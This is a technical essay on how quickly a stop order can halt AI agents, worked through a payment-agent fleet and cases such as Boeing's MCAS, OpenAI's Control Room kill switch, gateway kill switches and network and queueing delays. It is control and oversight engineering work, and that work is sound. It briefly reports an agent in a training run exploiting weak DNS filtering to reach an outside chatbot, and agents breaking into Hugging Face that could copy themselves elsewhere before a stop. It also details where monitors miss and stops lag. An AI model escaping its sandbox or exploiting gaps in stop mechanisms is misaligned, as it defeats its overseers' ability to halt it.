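Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX lacked the kind of demonstration that the NRC asks for. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail when a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines what Boeing had assumed about pilots.

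Boeing assumed, as US aviation guidance allowed, that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and act immediately to counter it. Boeing used this assumption to classify the hazard as "major", a less severe class than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and the class determined which safety requirements the design had to meet.

Boeing's simulator test moved the tail as MCAS would, so pilots felt heavier controls and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. It did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. HeraldNet's *Safety board* quotes Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, as saying, "That's the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator."

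Flight recorders allow a comparison of three crews who met the fault:

- On the Lion Air flight before the accident, with the same aircraft and a different crew, the pilots countered several nose-down movements. The captain then switched off the electric trim, which cut MCAS off from the tail. The crew flew on by hand and landed.
- On the Lion Air accident flight, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push with their own trim switches, but the last few only in part.
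- On the Ethiopian flight, the captain began to counter the first movement about three seconds after it ended. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the tail was still out of position and they had to keep pulling on the controls. Shortly before the crash, the recorder showed the electric trim working again.

The pilots in both accidents quickly countered the symptom, but they had much more trouble finding the cause and the matching procedure while dealing with several alerts at once. A test that measured only how soon a pilot touched the trim switch would have given a short and misleading reaction time. MCAS made this worse because it could start again five seconds after the pilots released their switches, so each correct response stopped it only briefly.

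The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots' response. It worked from preliminary accident reports and acknowledged that training, system design and the pilots' previous experience also influence how people react. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that may accompany a failure whenever they assume pilots will respond promptly. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that neither Boeing nor the FAA, the regulator that certified the aircraft, had correctly predicted how the crews would respond.

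A company that tests its payment operator with a single alarm and no other alerts repeats Boeing's mistake. In a real fault, the bank's fraud department may call, suppliers may complain and several dashboards may turn red, all for the same reason. A useful test measures how long the operator takes to stop the right fleet while all of this is happening.

### When people interrupt agents

Data on how people supervise AI agents come mainly from programming. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with more than 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent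 for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before it hands back to the user.

gu-log interprets this as a change of method, from checking every step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes the view that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since 9 percent is almost double 5 percent and also only four more turns in a hundred.

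An interruption rate is a poor substitute for a reaction time because it does not show how long the agent had been going wrong before the user stopped it, or how many bad turns ran to the end. Users may also interrupt because they have changed their minds. Turn length is more useful. Half of turns last about 45 seconds or less, as jc-aiwiki reports, while the longest 1 in 1,000 grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Someone watching a typical turn has less than a minute to notice an error and react. During a 45-minute turn, many users will be doing something else.

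When a person must approve each action before it runs, they don't have to react in time to stop it, but the warning from Amazon's Brandwine about careless reviewers still applies. Claude Code users accept 93 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which also describes users who stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93 percent alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have deserved approval, but it does mean that an operator who always clicks "approve" would look much like one who checks.

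### Testing the 15 seconds

NRC's comparison can be applied to the payment fleet. The budget allows 20 seconds for detection, so at worst 40 seconds remain when the alarm sounds. Delivery and settling may take 15 of them. That leaves the operator 25 seconds, which is the 15 for the decision plus the 10-second margin.

An operator who takes 19 seconds in a trial is within the 25 seconds available, so the action is feasible. With the factor of two, the company would have to plan for 38 seconds. The stop would then end 20 + 38 + 15 = 73 seconds after the first wrong payment, with a loss of up to $730,000. Even the 15 seconds budgeted for the operator would be too long, since doubling them brings the total to 65 seconds, over the 60-second limit. To pass, the operator would have to decide within 12.5 seconds in the trial.

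The factor may be too strict for an operator at a desk, who does not have to put on breathing apparatus or find a way through smoke. It may also be too lenient, because an office fault can be harder to recognise than a fire. Neither the nuclear guidance nor the figures on coding agents show which is true for payments, so the company has to time its own operators on unexpected faults, in the kind of drills a later section describes.

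The evidence shows that 15 seconds would require someone at the screen day and night, with no other duties that might come first. Similarly, the NRC does not let plants count fire brigade members among the operators for these actions. The operator also needs standing permission to stop the fleet and an alarm that can only mean one thing. If the same person watches several fleets, the alarm may have to wait behind other requests.

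Under those conditions, the operator is carrying out a preventive action. The company has already decided that this alarm means "stop", so relying on a person only adds a few seconds of delay and the risk that the operator is out of the room. An operator who investigates first needs minutes, and the fleet loses $600,000 in the first minute. A 60-second deadline therefore leaves little time for human judgement before the stop.

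### Hold first, review afterwards

The company can have a monitor trigger the hold described earlier and a person decide afterwards whether to release the queued payments. The 19 seconds of decision time then no longer cost $190,000. In the budget, removing the decision step reduces the total response time from 50 seconds to 35, and the operator can take ten minutes to look at the account numbers.

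The drawback is false alarms, and Anthropic's figures for Claude Code illustrate the trade-off. Its automatic mode uses a second model to check risky actions before they run. A fast first filter wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 6.6 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut the wrong flags to 0.4 percent but raised the misses to 17 percent. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate after both checks could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

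These rates come from programming, so they only illustrate the scale for payments. The fleet sends 20 payments a second. If the check wrongly flagged 0.4 percent of them, it would hold a good payment every 12.5 seconds, or about 6,900 a day. Reviewing them at one minute each would take more than fourteen people. If each flag stopped the whole fleet, the fleet would hardly run.

The company should therefore stop the fleet only after a burst of flags, such as ten within ten seconds, and could hold single payments as they are flagged. In normal operation, the check would produce fewer than one wrong flag in ten seconds on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of ten wrong flags in any ten seconds would be below one in 50 million. In the fault, where every payment is wrong and the check catches 83 percent of them, ten flags would arrive in less than a second.

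The weak point of this calculation is its assumption of independence. When a large supplier changes banks, hundreds of correct payments may look suspicious at once and stop the fleet unnecessarily. Misses also cluster. If a fault makes all 200 agents produce the same plausible but wrong account number, the check may miss it every time, even though it catches most other errors. The company still needs a person who can issue a stop, and a second signal that does not depend on the same check, such as the total paid to new accounts.

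Anthropic's design similarly limits the disruption from most false alarms. When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If no user is available, it ends the process.

The acceptable number of false holds depends on how much harm each one does. If a false hold costs the company $2,000 in staff time and late payments, the automatic hold pays for itself with up to 95 false holds for each real one, because the operator's 19 seconds cost $190,000 in a real fault. The acceptable number would be far lower for agents whose interruption does more harm, such as those that answer emergency calls.

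The financial break-even point allows too many false alarms, however, because it ignores their effect on the reviewer. After 94 false holds, a person is likely to release the 95th out of habit, and if that one is real, the losses resume at $10,000 a second. Reducing false alarms is therefore worth more than the money it saves directly.

A cautious release limits the damage if the decision to release is wrong. The captain on the earlier Lion Air flight turned the electric trim back on, saw the problem return almost immediately and switched it off again for the rest of the flight. The payment company can test its decision in the same way by releasing one agent and keeping the other 199 on hold. In a minute that agent sends six payments worth at most $3,000 in total, and the reviewer can check every account number before releasing the rest.

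## The path of a stop command through an AI agent system

A monitor that holds the payment fleet automatically saves the operator's 19 seconds, but its command still follows much the same path as one from a person. The budget allows 10 seconds for delivery and 5 for settling. Whether that is enough depends on every component along the path from the stop button to the bank.

The table shows how one stop order moves through a simple design for the fleet, with invented delays. Each agent runs in a worker, a process on one of the company's servers, and works in ten-second cycles. In each cycle, its model takes 7 seconds to write a payment instruction, a tool takes 1 second to prepare and submit the payment, and the bank takes 2 seconds to process it. The agent checks for a stop order only at the start of a cycle.

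| Hop | What takes time | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Button | The operator confirms the order in a dialog | 2 s |
| Permission check | The console looks up whether this person may stop the fleet | 1 s |
| Control service | A central server records the order | 1 s |
| Message to the workers | Each worker fetches the list of current orders every 15 seconds | 15 s |
| Agent loop | The model finishes its instruction | 7 s |
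| Tool | The tool prepares and submits the payment | 1 s |
| Outside service | The bank processes the payment | 2 s |

The total is 29 seconds, nearly double the budgeted time. An agent that checked for a stop order just before one arrived will start one more payment, so 26 of the 29 seconds are delivery and 3 are settling. If detection and decision also used their full allowances, the last wrong payment would clear after 64 seconds, 4 seconds past the deadline.

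### From the button to the workers

Override latency starts when someone gives the stop order, so time spent logging in before the stop button appears counts as decision time, while time spent entering a confirmation code after the press counts as delivery time. The fleet loses money at the same rate during both. The company can avoid most of both delays by authorizing the people on call in advance to stop the fleet and keeping their console logged in. This makes it easier to stop the fleet by mistake or out of malice, but the company can still require a second person's approval for the restart, when there is time for it.

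The control service can pass the order on by push or by polling. With a push, it sends a message over a connection that each worker keeps open, which normally takes a fraction of a second. Heavy traffic can delay the message, and a worker that has lost its connection misses it. With polling, each worker fetches the current orders at fixed intervals, as in the table, and picks up the order at its next successful fetch. Many designs use both, in case a pushed message is lost. The stop is then usually fast, but the company can only promise the time that polling gives.

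Some systems stop an agent by withdrawing its permissions. The delay then comes from caching, which means storing an earlier answer to avoid asking again. Many services accept signed access tokens, which are digital passes they can verify without contacting the issuer. These tokens commonly stay valid for an hour. If the bank accepted them and the company withdrew the fleet's access just after the agents had renewed their tokens, the agents could keep making payments for the rest of the hour, at a cost of up to $36 million.

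### How long a polled or cached stop can take

The same bound applies to polling and caching:

longest stop time = transit time + interval + longest uninterruptible step

- The transit time is what the order needs to travel between components, 4 seconds in the table.
- The interval is the polling interval or the cache lifetime, 15 seconds here.
- The longest uninterruptible step is the longest stretch of work that nothing can break off once it has begun. For the payment agents it is the whole cycle of 10 seconds.

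In the worst case, a worker fetches the list just before the order enters it and so uses the old list for a full interval. Just before the next fetch, the agent checks the old list, finds no order and begins another cycle. If the path contains several caches in a row, their lifetimes add up. For example, if the control service itself refreshed its list from another system every 30 seconds, the fleet's 29 seconds would become 59.

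A single worker waits half the polling interval on average. But the fleet has stopped only when its last worker has, and if 200 workers fetch at random moments, the last one waits on average more than 14.9 of the 15 seconds. The polling delay for a fleet-wide stop is therefore almost always close to the full interval. Because the workers drop out steadily during that time, the delay costs about $75,000, rather than the $150,000 it would cost if they all ran for the full 15 seconds.

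Polling every second would cut the total to 15 seconds, exactly the most that delivery and settling may take together. Polling even faster would save almost no time, because most of the remaining delay comes from waiting for the current step to finish. An agent that runs a 20-minute data import as one uninterruptible step may need 20 minutes to stop, however often its worker fetches the list.

### Checks inside the agent's loop

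Checking for a stop command more often within the agent's cycle shortens the longest step. OpenAI's *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets* divides the cycle of Codex, the company's coding agent, into three stages. Servers validate and process the request, the model generates its output (called inference), and the client runs tools and assembles the model's next input. A loop that checks for a stop command only between cycles has to finish all three stages first.

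A further check is most useful just before a tool runs, because the model's text usually does no harm until a tool acts on it. In the payment fleet, this check would cut the longest delivery time from 26 seconds to 19. The worker would only need to read a list it already holds.

A program can also try to cancel a model's output during generation, but a confirmation is weak evidence that the cancellation worked. In *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API*, a post on a Microsoft support site, Jha (2025) describes cancelling a long response within a second of requesting it. The status changed to "cancelled", but a few minutes later it read "completed" and the response was there. This is one user's report about one model, and the fault may no longer exist. The report matches Khan's finding that tools can finish their work after a framework has confirmed a cancellation.

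### Grace periods for tools and subprocesses

A tool is often a separate program, and it may have started other programs. On Unix-like systems, which most servers run, an operator ends a program by sending it a signal. SIGTERM requests an exit. The program can finish its work and clean up before exiting, or it can ignore the signal. SIGKILL ends the program at once, and the program cannot ignore it. Management software usually sends SIGTERM, waits for a grace period and then sends SIGKILL to whatever is still running.

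Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters of servers, waits 30 seconds by default between sending SIGTERM and SIGKILL. If the payment agents ignored SIGTERM, the fleet could lose up to $300,000 during this grace period alone. This can happen through a common packaging mistake in which a startup script launches the agent and receives SIGTERM but doesn't forward it, so the agent keeps working until SIGKILL arrives. The company can set a shorter grace period, but it also has to test that the agent starts no new payments once SIGTERM arrives.

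On an ordinary Unix system, killing a program with SIGKILL does not necessarily end the programs it started, so an operator who kills an agent may leave its tools running. Putting each agent and its tools in one container, an isolated compartment that the system can shut down as a whole, avoids this.

Workflow engines, which run long jobs as a series of recorded steps so that a job can resume after a crash, add a different kind of delay. In Temporal, for example, a running step normally receives a cancellation only in the reply to a heartbeat, a short message the step sends to report that it is still working. If a step sends a heartbeat every 20 seconds, the cancellation can take 20 seconds to arrive, and a step that sends none runs to its end. Temporal's libraries also hold back some heartbeats to reduce traffic, so the maximum delay depends on the time between the heartbeats they actually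 send, which may be longer than the interval the programmer set.

### Control Room's 35 seconds

Few developers publish a stop time for their own systems. OpenAI published one on 9 November 2026, when it announced a system that tracks and stops the jobs in its research infrastructure, including training runs, evaluations and data processing. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the models OpenAI's customers use run on separate servers, and that the company already had ways to take down models there.

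ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) describes the path of a stop command. When a job starts, it registers with Control Room and receives an identifier tied to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run. The job attaches this identifier to every request for model output. Before the inference engine, the software that runs the model, fulfils a request, it checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. To stop a job, a person or a monitoring system instructs Control Room to mark the identifier as stopped. The engine's next check fails and the job gets no more output, although its own code keeps running.

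OpenAI attributes the delay to a cache of these permissions, which it needs because of the number of requests. The cache makes 35 seconds a maximum rather than a fixed delay. A job whose cached permission is about to expire will stop almost at once, while a job that has just renewed it can continue for most of the 35 seconds. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. Exactly zero is impossible because a stop command takes time to travel, but Control Room could get close by sending each command to the caches as soon as it is issued.

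The figure covers less than an operator might assume:

- It leaves out the time to detect a problem and decide on a stop, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. OpenAI's post counts from the decision, while Raj counts from the moment Control Room receives the instruction. The difference is negligible if a monitor sends the order itself, but a person might need minutes to find the right job.
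- It ends with the last model output. A script that an agent launched before the stop can continue without the model, because the job's code is still running. In the terms used for the payment fleet, 35 seconds covers the delivery of the stop to the model and leaves out settling.
- It is OpenAI's own figure. CIOL notes that the company has published no independent results for different operating conditions, and no count of how often it has used the system.

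In September, an agent in a training run exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates site names into network addresses, to consult an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later. The automatic stop that OpenAI expected did not happen, staff were unsure whether to stop the run, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. The 35 seconds is less than half a percent of that delay. OpenAI uses the incident as an example of successful monitoring and does not claim that Control Room would have shortened it. A dependable automatic stop order would have shortened it, and OpenAI says its monitors can now send one to Control Room when an alert is severe enough.

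Even so, a fast model can do a lot in 35 seconds. OpenAI reports that inference in its agent loops sped up from 65 tokens (words or parts of words) a second to nearly 1,000. Between the order and the last output, an agent could produce about 2,300 tokens at the old speed and up to 35,000 at the new one, enough for many more commands. The harm rate rises with the model's speed, so a cache lifetime that was safe for one model may be too long for a faster successor.

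The design's main strength is that OpenAI put the check in the few centrally managed pieces of software that all research inference passes through. Researchers write the code of their own jobs and change it often, so a mistake in that code could disable a stop that relied on it. The identifier lets Control Room stop one job everywhere and leave the others running, even when the job uses several models on different engines or shares an engine with other jobs. The check works only if nobody can get around it, and Diario TI reports that OpenAI continuously sweeps for unauthorized launches.

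### Stopping agents at a gateway

Companies that do not run their own models can put a similar check in a gateway, a server through which all traffic of a certain kind has to pass. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, introduced such a product, AI Kill Switch, in November. CrowdStrike says in its press release that a defender can end an agent "where it runs", prevent it from restarting and cut off its network access, but also that the agent stops "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", meaning the computer that hosts it. DQ Channels, a trade publication, also lists termination on the endpoint as planned.

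According to CrowdStrike's product page, its gateway cuts off access to chosen models or model providers, and stops aimed at one type of agent are "coming soon". Until then, an administrator who halts one misbehaving agent will probably also halt every other program that reaches the same model through the gateway, so a false alarm could interrupt all of them.

MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, offers finer control. Its customers can stop a single request, a conversation, one agent or everything belonging to one customer account, and all the company's model gateways then block that traffic simultaneously. Operators can reverse a stop, which returns the agent to its state before the stop. MuleSoft argues, much as Herrmann does, that people act earlier on a suspicion when a mistaken stop loses only seconds. Reversing a stop restores only the agent's own state, though,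 and does not recall any e-mail the agent had already sent.

Neither CrowdStrike's press release nor MuleSoft's post gives a stop time. MuleSoft writes that a hard stop cuts traffic "immediately", which a customer cannot compare with a deadline. OpenAI's 35 seconds may be slower, but an engineer could enter it in a response-time budget.

A gateway in front of the model has the same gap as Control Room, because programs the agent has already started can continue without the model. According to Gulf News, August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that emergency controls may have to both restrict network access and interrupt the link between agents and the infrastructure running their models. Interrupting that link prevents new decisions, and restricting network access stops programs that are still running from reaching anything outside.

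For the payment fleet, the best gateway is the one closest to the harm, which is the server that forwards payments to the bank. The fleet sends only 20 payments a second, so that server can look up the stop order for each payment without a cache. The order would still take 4 seconds to reach the control service's list, and payments already at the bank would take up to 2 more seconds to finish. The longest override latency would fall from 29 seconds to 6 without any change to the agents, the workers or the bank. The 200 workers can receive the order later, because they can't move any money once the server stops forwarding payments.

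This works only for harm that passes through the gateway. If the agents held credentials for a second bank, the server would not intercept payments made through that bank. If they also sent confidential invoices by e-mail, the mail server would need its own check.

### Payments already on their way

Once a payment is with the bank, it has passed the commit point, so staff have to find out whether it is pending, completed or still possible to stop, as Gulf News points out. The company can delete a payment that is still in its own queue without asking anyone. If the bank collects transfers for an overnight batch, the company may be able to cancel them the same day. In the euro area's instant payment scheme, the money normally reaches the recipient within ten seconds, and after that the sender can only request its return. The recipient may refuse or have already moved the money on.

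Override latency ends when the last payment clears. Refunds reduce the loss but don't shorten the latency. Because they can take weeks, a company that counted them as part of the stop would have no usable figure for its deadline.

Stopping an agent prevents further wrong changes to records but does not correct those it has already made. If it has overwritten 300 suppliers' bank details, staff have to restore the old values, ideally from a log the agent could not alter. They also have to look for scheduled payments that would still use the wrong details. Restarting before these checks are complete could cause the same harm again.

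### Abrupt and orderly stops

Machine designers have long distinguished between cutting the power and stopping in a controlled way. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- **Category 0** removes power from the machine's drives at once, and the machine comes to rest by itself.
- **Category 1** uses the power to bring the machine to a controlled stop and then removes it.
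- **Category 2** also brings the machine to a controlled stop but leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them based on the risks. If the power is simply removed, a heavy roller may coast for much longer than its motor would take to brake it, and a robot arm without a mechanical brake may drop its load.

Sending SIGKILL to every payment agent is roughly the software equivalent of a category 0 stop. At any moment, about 20 payments are still in preparation and about 40 are with the bank. SIGKILL prevents the 20, worth $10,000. It also ends the agents before they can record the bank's answers on the other 40, so the company no longer has a reliable record of $20,000 in payments. If the restarted agents repeat every payment without a recorded answer, they will pay 40 suppliers twice. Giving each payment a unique number would prevent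 this, because the bank could recognise and reject repeats.

An orderly stop resembles category 1. The agents start no new payments, discard those in preparation, wait up to 2 seconds for the bank's answers, record them and exit. This prevents the same $10,000 and leaves complete records. The difference between an abrupt and an orderly stop matters more for tasks with several steps. An agent moving customer data may delete the old copy before it finishes writing the new one, and an abrupt stop between those steps would lose data that an orderly stop would keep.

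The hold described earlier, in which agents keep running while their payments queue, resembles category 2. The standard rules out this category for emergency stops because a machine that still has power can start again. A hold has the same weakness if the agents themselves enforce it. A hold enforced by the payment server is much safer, because a faulty agent's payments will not leave the company, however many it creates.

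An orderly stop is hardest to justify when the agent is working against its operator, because it gives the agent a warning and a few seconds to act. An agent like those that broke into Hugging Face could use that time to start a copy of itself elsewhere. An abrupt cut is then safer, even if records are lost. In many systems, the operator can avoid the choice by cutting off what the agent can reach before giving it time to finish. For the payment fleet, the payment server would first refuse new payments. The agents would then receive SIGTERM and have 5 seconds to record the bank's answers, with outside access only to read those answers. SIGKILL would end any agent still running after that.

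## How network jitter and load spikes make a stop late

The payment fleet's worst-case stop times, 29 seconds with polling workers and 6 seconds with a check at the payment server, hold only if no hop takes longer than its listed time. But a stop order travels over networks and waits at servers that also handle other work, and during an incident the travel and the waiting can both take far longer than usual.

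### Queues and lost packets

A message crosses a network as packets, small blocks of data that routers pass from one link to the next. When packets reach a router faster than the next link can carry them, they wait in a queue. The queue's length keeps changing, so two packets sent a second apart can take different times over the same route. These queues cause much of the jitter on a busy path.

Jitter is tiny on a quiet path. *C-POD* (2026), which describes a system for sharing wireless test equipment, measures it in a steady stream of data from Amazon's cloud to a remote server. The gaps between packets varied by 0.6 milliseconds on average, and by less than 1 millisecond 95 percent of the time. One millisecond is one ten-thousandth of the 10 seconds that the fleet allows for delivery.

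A crowded link adds more delay. Briscoe, De Schepper and colleagues report in *Low Latency, Low Loss, and Scalable Throughput (L4S) Internet Service* that spikes of hundreds of milliseconds are not uncommon, even with the best current methods of keeping queues short. These spikes occur when a large transfer shares the link, so a backup or an agent uploading files can delay a stop order. A half-second spike would still use only a twentieth of the allowance. Delays become much longer when the queue is full and the router discards packets.

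*The Missing Dimensions in Geo-Distributed Database Evaluation* (2026) puts typical packet loss in large clouds below 0.1 percent, but at 1 to 2 percent under high load or in some companies' own networks. Most programs recover from a loss through TCP, in which the receiver confirms what arrives and the sender repeats any packet whose confirmation is overdue. *Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer* (Paxson, Allman and colleagues, 2011) specifies that the sender should wait 1 second on a new connection and must double the wait each time it expires. If the network loses the opening packet four times in a row, the sender retries 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds after the first attempt, and only the last retry gets through.

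The table shows how likely such runs are if losses are independent. The last column uses the highest loss rate that Google Cloud (2019) reported between servers in one of its regions during an outage described below.

| Losses in a row | Added delay | Chance at 0.1% loss | Chance at 2% loss | Chance at 33% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 3 |
| 2 | 3 s | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 9 |
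| 3 | 7 s | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 28 |
| 4 | 15 s | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 84 |

If the fleet's control service pushes the stop order over a new connection to each worker, four losses are enough to exceed the 10-second delivery allowance. Three losses add 7 seconds, which also exceeds the allowance if the button, the permission check and the control service have already used their 4 seconds, for a total of 11.

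After a loss during the opening, the sender also has to start its timer at 3 seconds when it begins to send data. Losing one opening packet and then the order itself twice therefore adds 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 seconds.

Jitter lengthens these waits as well. Once a connection is in use, the sender sets its timer to the smoothed round-trip time plus four times the typical variation, with a recommended minimum of 1 second, though Linux normally uses 0.2 seconds. If congestion raises the round trip to 0.4 seconds and the variation to 0.3, the timer becomes 0.4 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.6 seconds. Because the timer doubles after each loss, four losses in a row add a delay of 24 seconds.

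The waits are deliberately long because if every sender repeated lost packets immediately, the repeats would fill the same queues that had caused the loss. Paxson and colleagues write that the Internet relies to a considerable degree on the rule that sets these waits to avoid congestion collapse. A stop order of a few hundred bytes is too small to congest the network, but it has to wait as long as a packet from a video upload.

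### One late agent in 200

In the earlier example, each agent had a one-in-100 chance of receiving the stop late, which made 87 percent of fleet-wide stops slow. If engineers reduce that chance to one in 1,000, at least one of the 200 agents will still be late in about 18 percent of stops (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). For the fleet to be late only once in 1,000 stops, each agent can be late only about once in 200,000.

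*The Tail at Scale* reports the same effect on a smaller scale in a Google service that sends each request to a very large number of servers. At the 99th percentile, a single server took 10 milliseconds to answer, but getting answers from all the servers took 140 milliseconds. Getting answers from the fastest 95 percent took 70 milliseconds, so waiting for the last 5 percent accounted for half the delay.

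The 18 percent figure applies when each agent's delay is independent of the others. If all 200 workers sit behind one router that is slow once in 1,000 stops, the fleet is late in only 0.1 percent of stops, but all 200 agents are late at once. Over 1,000 stops, the expected number of late agents is 200 either way, and if each is equally late, so is the expected loss. But the worst case is larger when the whole fleet is late together. A single agent that stops 20 seconds late sends two more payments, worth $1,000 in total. If the whole fleet stops 20 seconds late, the company loses another $200,000, which would bring the total loss to $700,000 if the stop had already used its full 50 seconds.

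When harm adds up across agents, delays that hit many agents at once are therefore more dangerous, although they make late stops rarer. Independent delays are more dangerous if any single agent could do something irreversible, such as deleting a database, because one late agent is enough to cause the harm and they would leave at least one still running in 18 percent of stops.

Enforcing the stop at the payment server keeps the chance of lateness at one in 1,000, because the order then has only one recipient. That figure may still be too low during congestion, because engineers usually measure it on ordinary days. Congestion lasts for minutes or hours, and most deliveries may be late during that time.

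### A server near its limit

Servers have queues too. Suppose the control service runs on one server that handles 100 requests a second on average, one at a time and in order of arrival. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time a request spends there, including its own processing, is

average time = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of requests the server can handle per second and λ is the number that arrive. The model assumes that requests arrive at random, that processing times vary randomly around their average, and that the queue can grow without limit.

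| Requests arriving per second | Average time at the server |
|---|---|
| 50 | 20 milliseconds |
| 90 | 100 milliseconds |
| 99 | 1 second |
| 150 | No stable average; about 30 seconds after one minute |

Raising the load from 50 to 99 requests a second makes the average time 50 times as long, because random arrivals come in bunches and a server with almost no spare capacity takes a long time to clear each bunch. In this model, one request in 1,000 takes at least about seven times the average, so an unlucky stop order could take 7 seconds or more at 99 requests a second. The queue takes several minutes at that load to build up to these delays, so a brief burst does less harm.

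Above 100 requests a second, the formula no longer applies and the queue keeps growing. At 150, 50 more requests arrive each second than the server can handle. After a minute, 3,000 are waiting, and a new one has to wait 30 seconds. If arrivals then fall to 50 a second, the server needs another minute to clear the backlog, so a stop order can be late even after the surge ends.

Suppose the overload begins with the fleet's first wrong payment and the operator issues the stop after 35 seconds, as the budget allows. By then 1,750 requests are ahead of the stop, so it waits 17.5 seconds. On a quiet day it would have passed through the server in 20 milliseconds. With 5 seconds for settling, the incident would last 57.5 seconds. Any further delay of more than 2.5 seconds, such as one caused by two lost packets, would push it past the 60-second deadline.

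### Why the surge comes with the emergency

In the payment fleet, the queue is rarely full, but it is more likely to be full when a stop is needed, because the fault that makes the stop necessary also sends traffic along the stop's path.

On an ordinary day, the control server might receive 50 requests a second: 20 from the payment server looking up each payment, 13 from workers fetching their orders, and 17 from status reports and staff screens. During the fault, the bank rejects some payments and the agents retry them. The monitor sends alerts. Staff in several departments open the same dashboard and reload it when it is slow.

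Retries can then keep the server overloaded after the original disturbance has passed. Suppose each program waits a second or two for an answer, then tries again, sending each request three times before giving up. The ordinary 50 requests a second become 150. The server spends much of its time answering requests whose senders have stopped waiting, so more programs time out and try again. The server recovers only if new requests fall below about 33 a second or the programs stop retrying.

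Agents can also overload shared systems without any fault in the company's own software, as happened when OpenAI's software store went down before the Hugging Face break-in. A stop order that depended on that store would have failed when the agents' behaviour made it necessary.

### Google's engineers in their own traffic jam

On Sunday, 2 June 2019, two normally harmless settings and a software bug combined to make Google's maintenance software shut down programs that control the company's network in several locations at once. The network kept running without them for several minutes and then lost capacity. Sloss (2019) writes in *An update on Sunday's service disruption* that the affected regions stopped using more than half of their network capacity, and that the traffic did not fit into the rest.

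According to Google Cloud's report, the maintenance event began at 11:45 Pacific time, and engineers received an alert two minutes after the failure began. By 13:01, they had found the cause and halted the maintenance software, 76 minutes after it started. A rebuilt network configuration began to roll out at 14:03, and full service returned at 16:10. The company's target for diagnosing and correcting such a fault was a few minutes.

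The engineers' tools used the same congested network, which significantly hampered their work, according to the report. Google had backup plans for this, including sending engineers to secure facilities built to survive the worst failures, but carrying them out took more time. Sloss adds that the congestion slowed the restoration of the correct settings. The two accounts differ on how quickly engineers found the cause. Sloss, writing the day after, says they found it quickly, whereas the later report gives the time as 13:01.

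Google's accounts are good evidence that a shared path can slow a response. They do not show how much of the 76 minutes the congestion caused, because the fault was also hard to understand and had destroyed configuration data. Halting the maintenance software did not end the outage, because the damage had already happened.

The outage also disrupted Cloud Endpoints, a Google service that customers use to control access to their programs. From noon on the Sunday until late on Tuesday morning, half of the attempts to update its settings failed. After that, updates succeeded but could take up to an hour to take effect, instead of less than a minute. A customer who stopped agents by changing such a setting could have missed a 60-second deadline days after Google had repaired its network.

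The outage raised the median delay in Google's Spanner database only modestly and for brief periods, but it raised the 99th-percentile delay in one eastern region by 2 seconds for over an hour.

### Waymo's queue for human help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The power cut created a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

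Waymo (2026) gave more detail to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. The requests began to rise well above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo notes that not all of these stops happened at dark traffic lights and that over 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself.

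These were calls for help, not stop orders, so the case does not measure override latency. It shows that requests to human responders queue as they would at a server, and that one event can make hundreds of machines send requests at the same moment. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who saw an "operational management failure" and no sign of a software failure in the cars.

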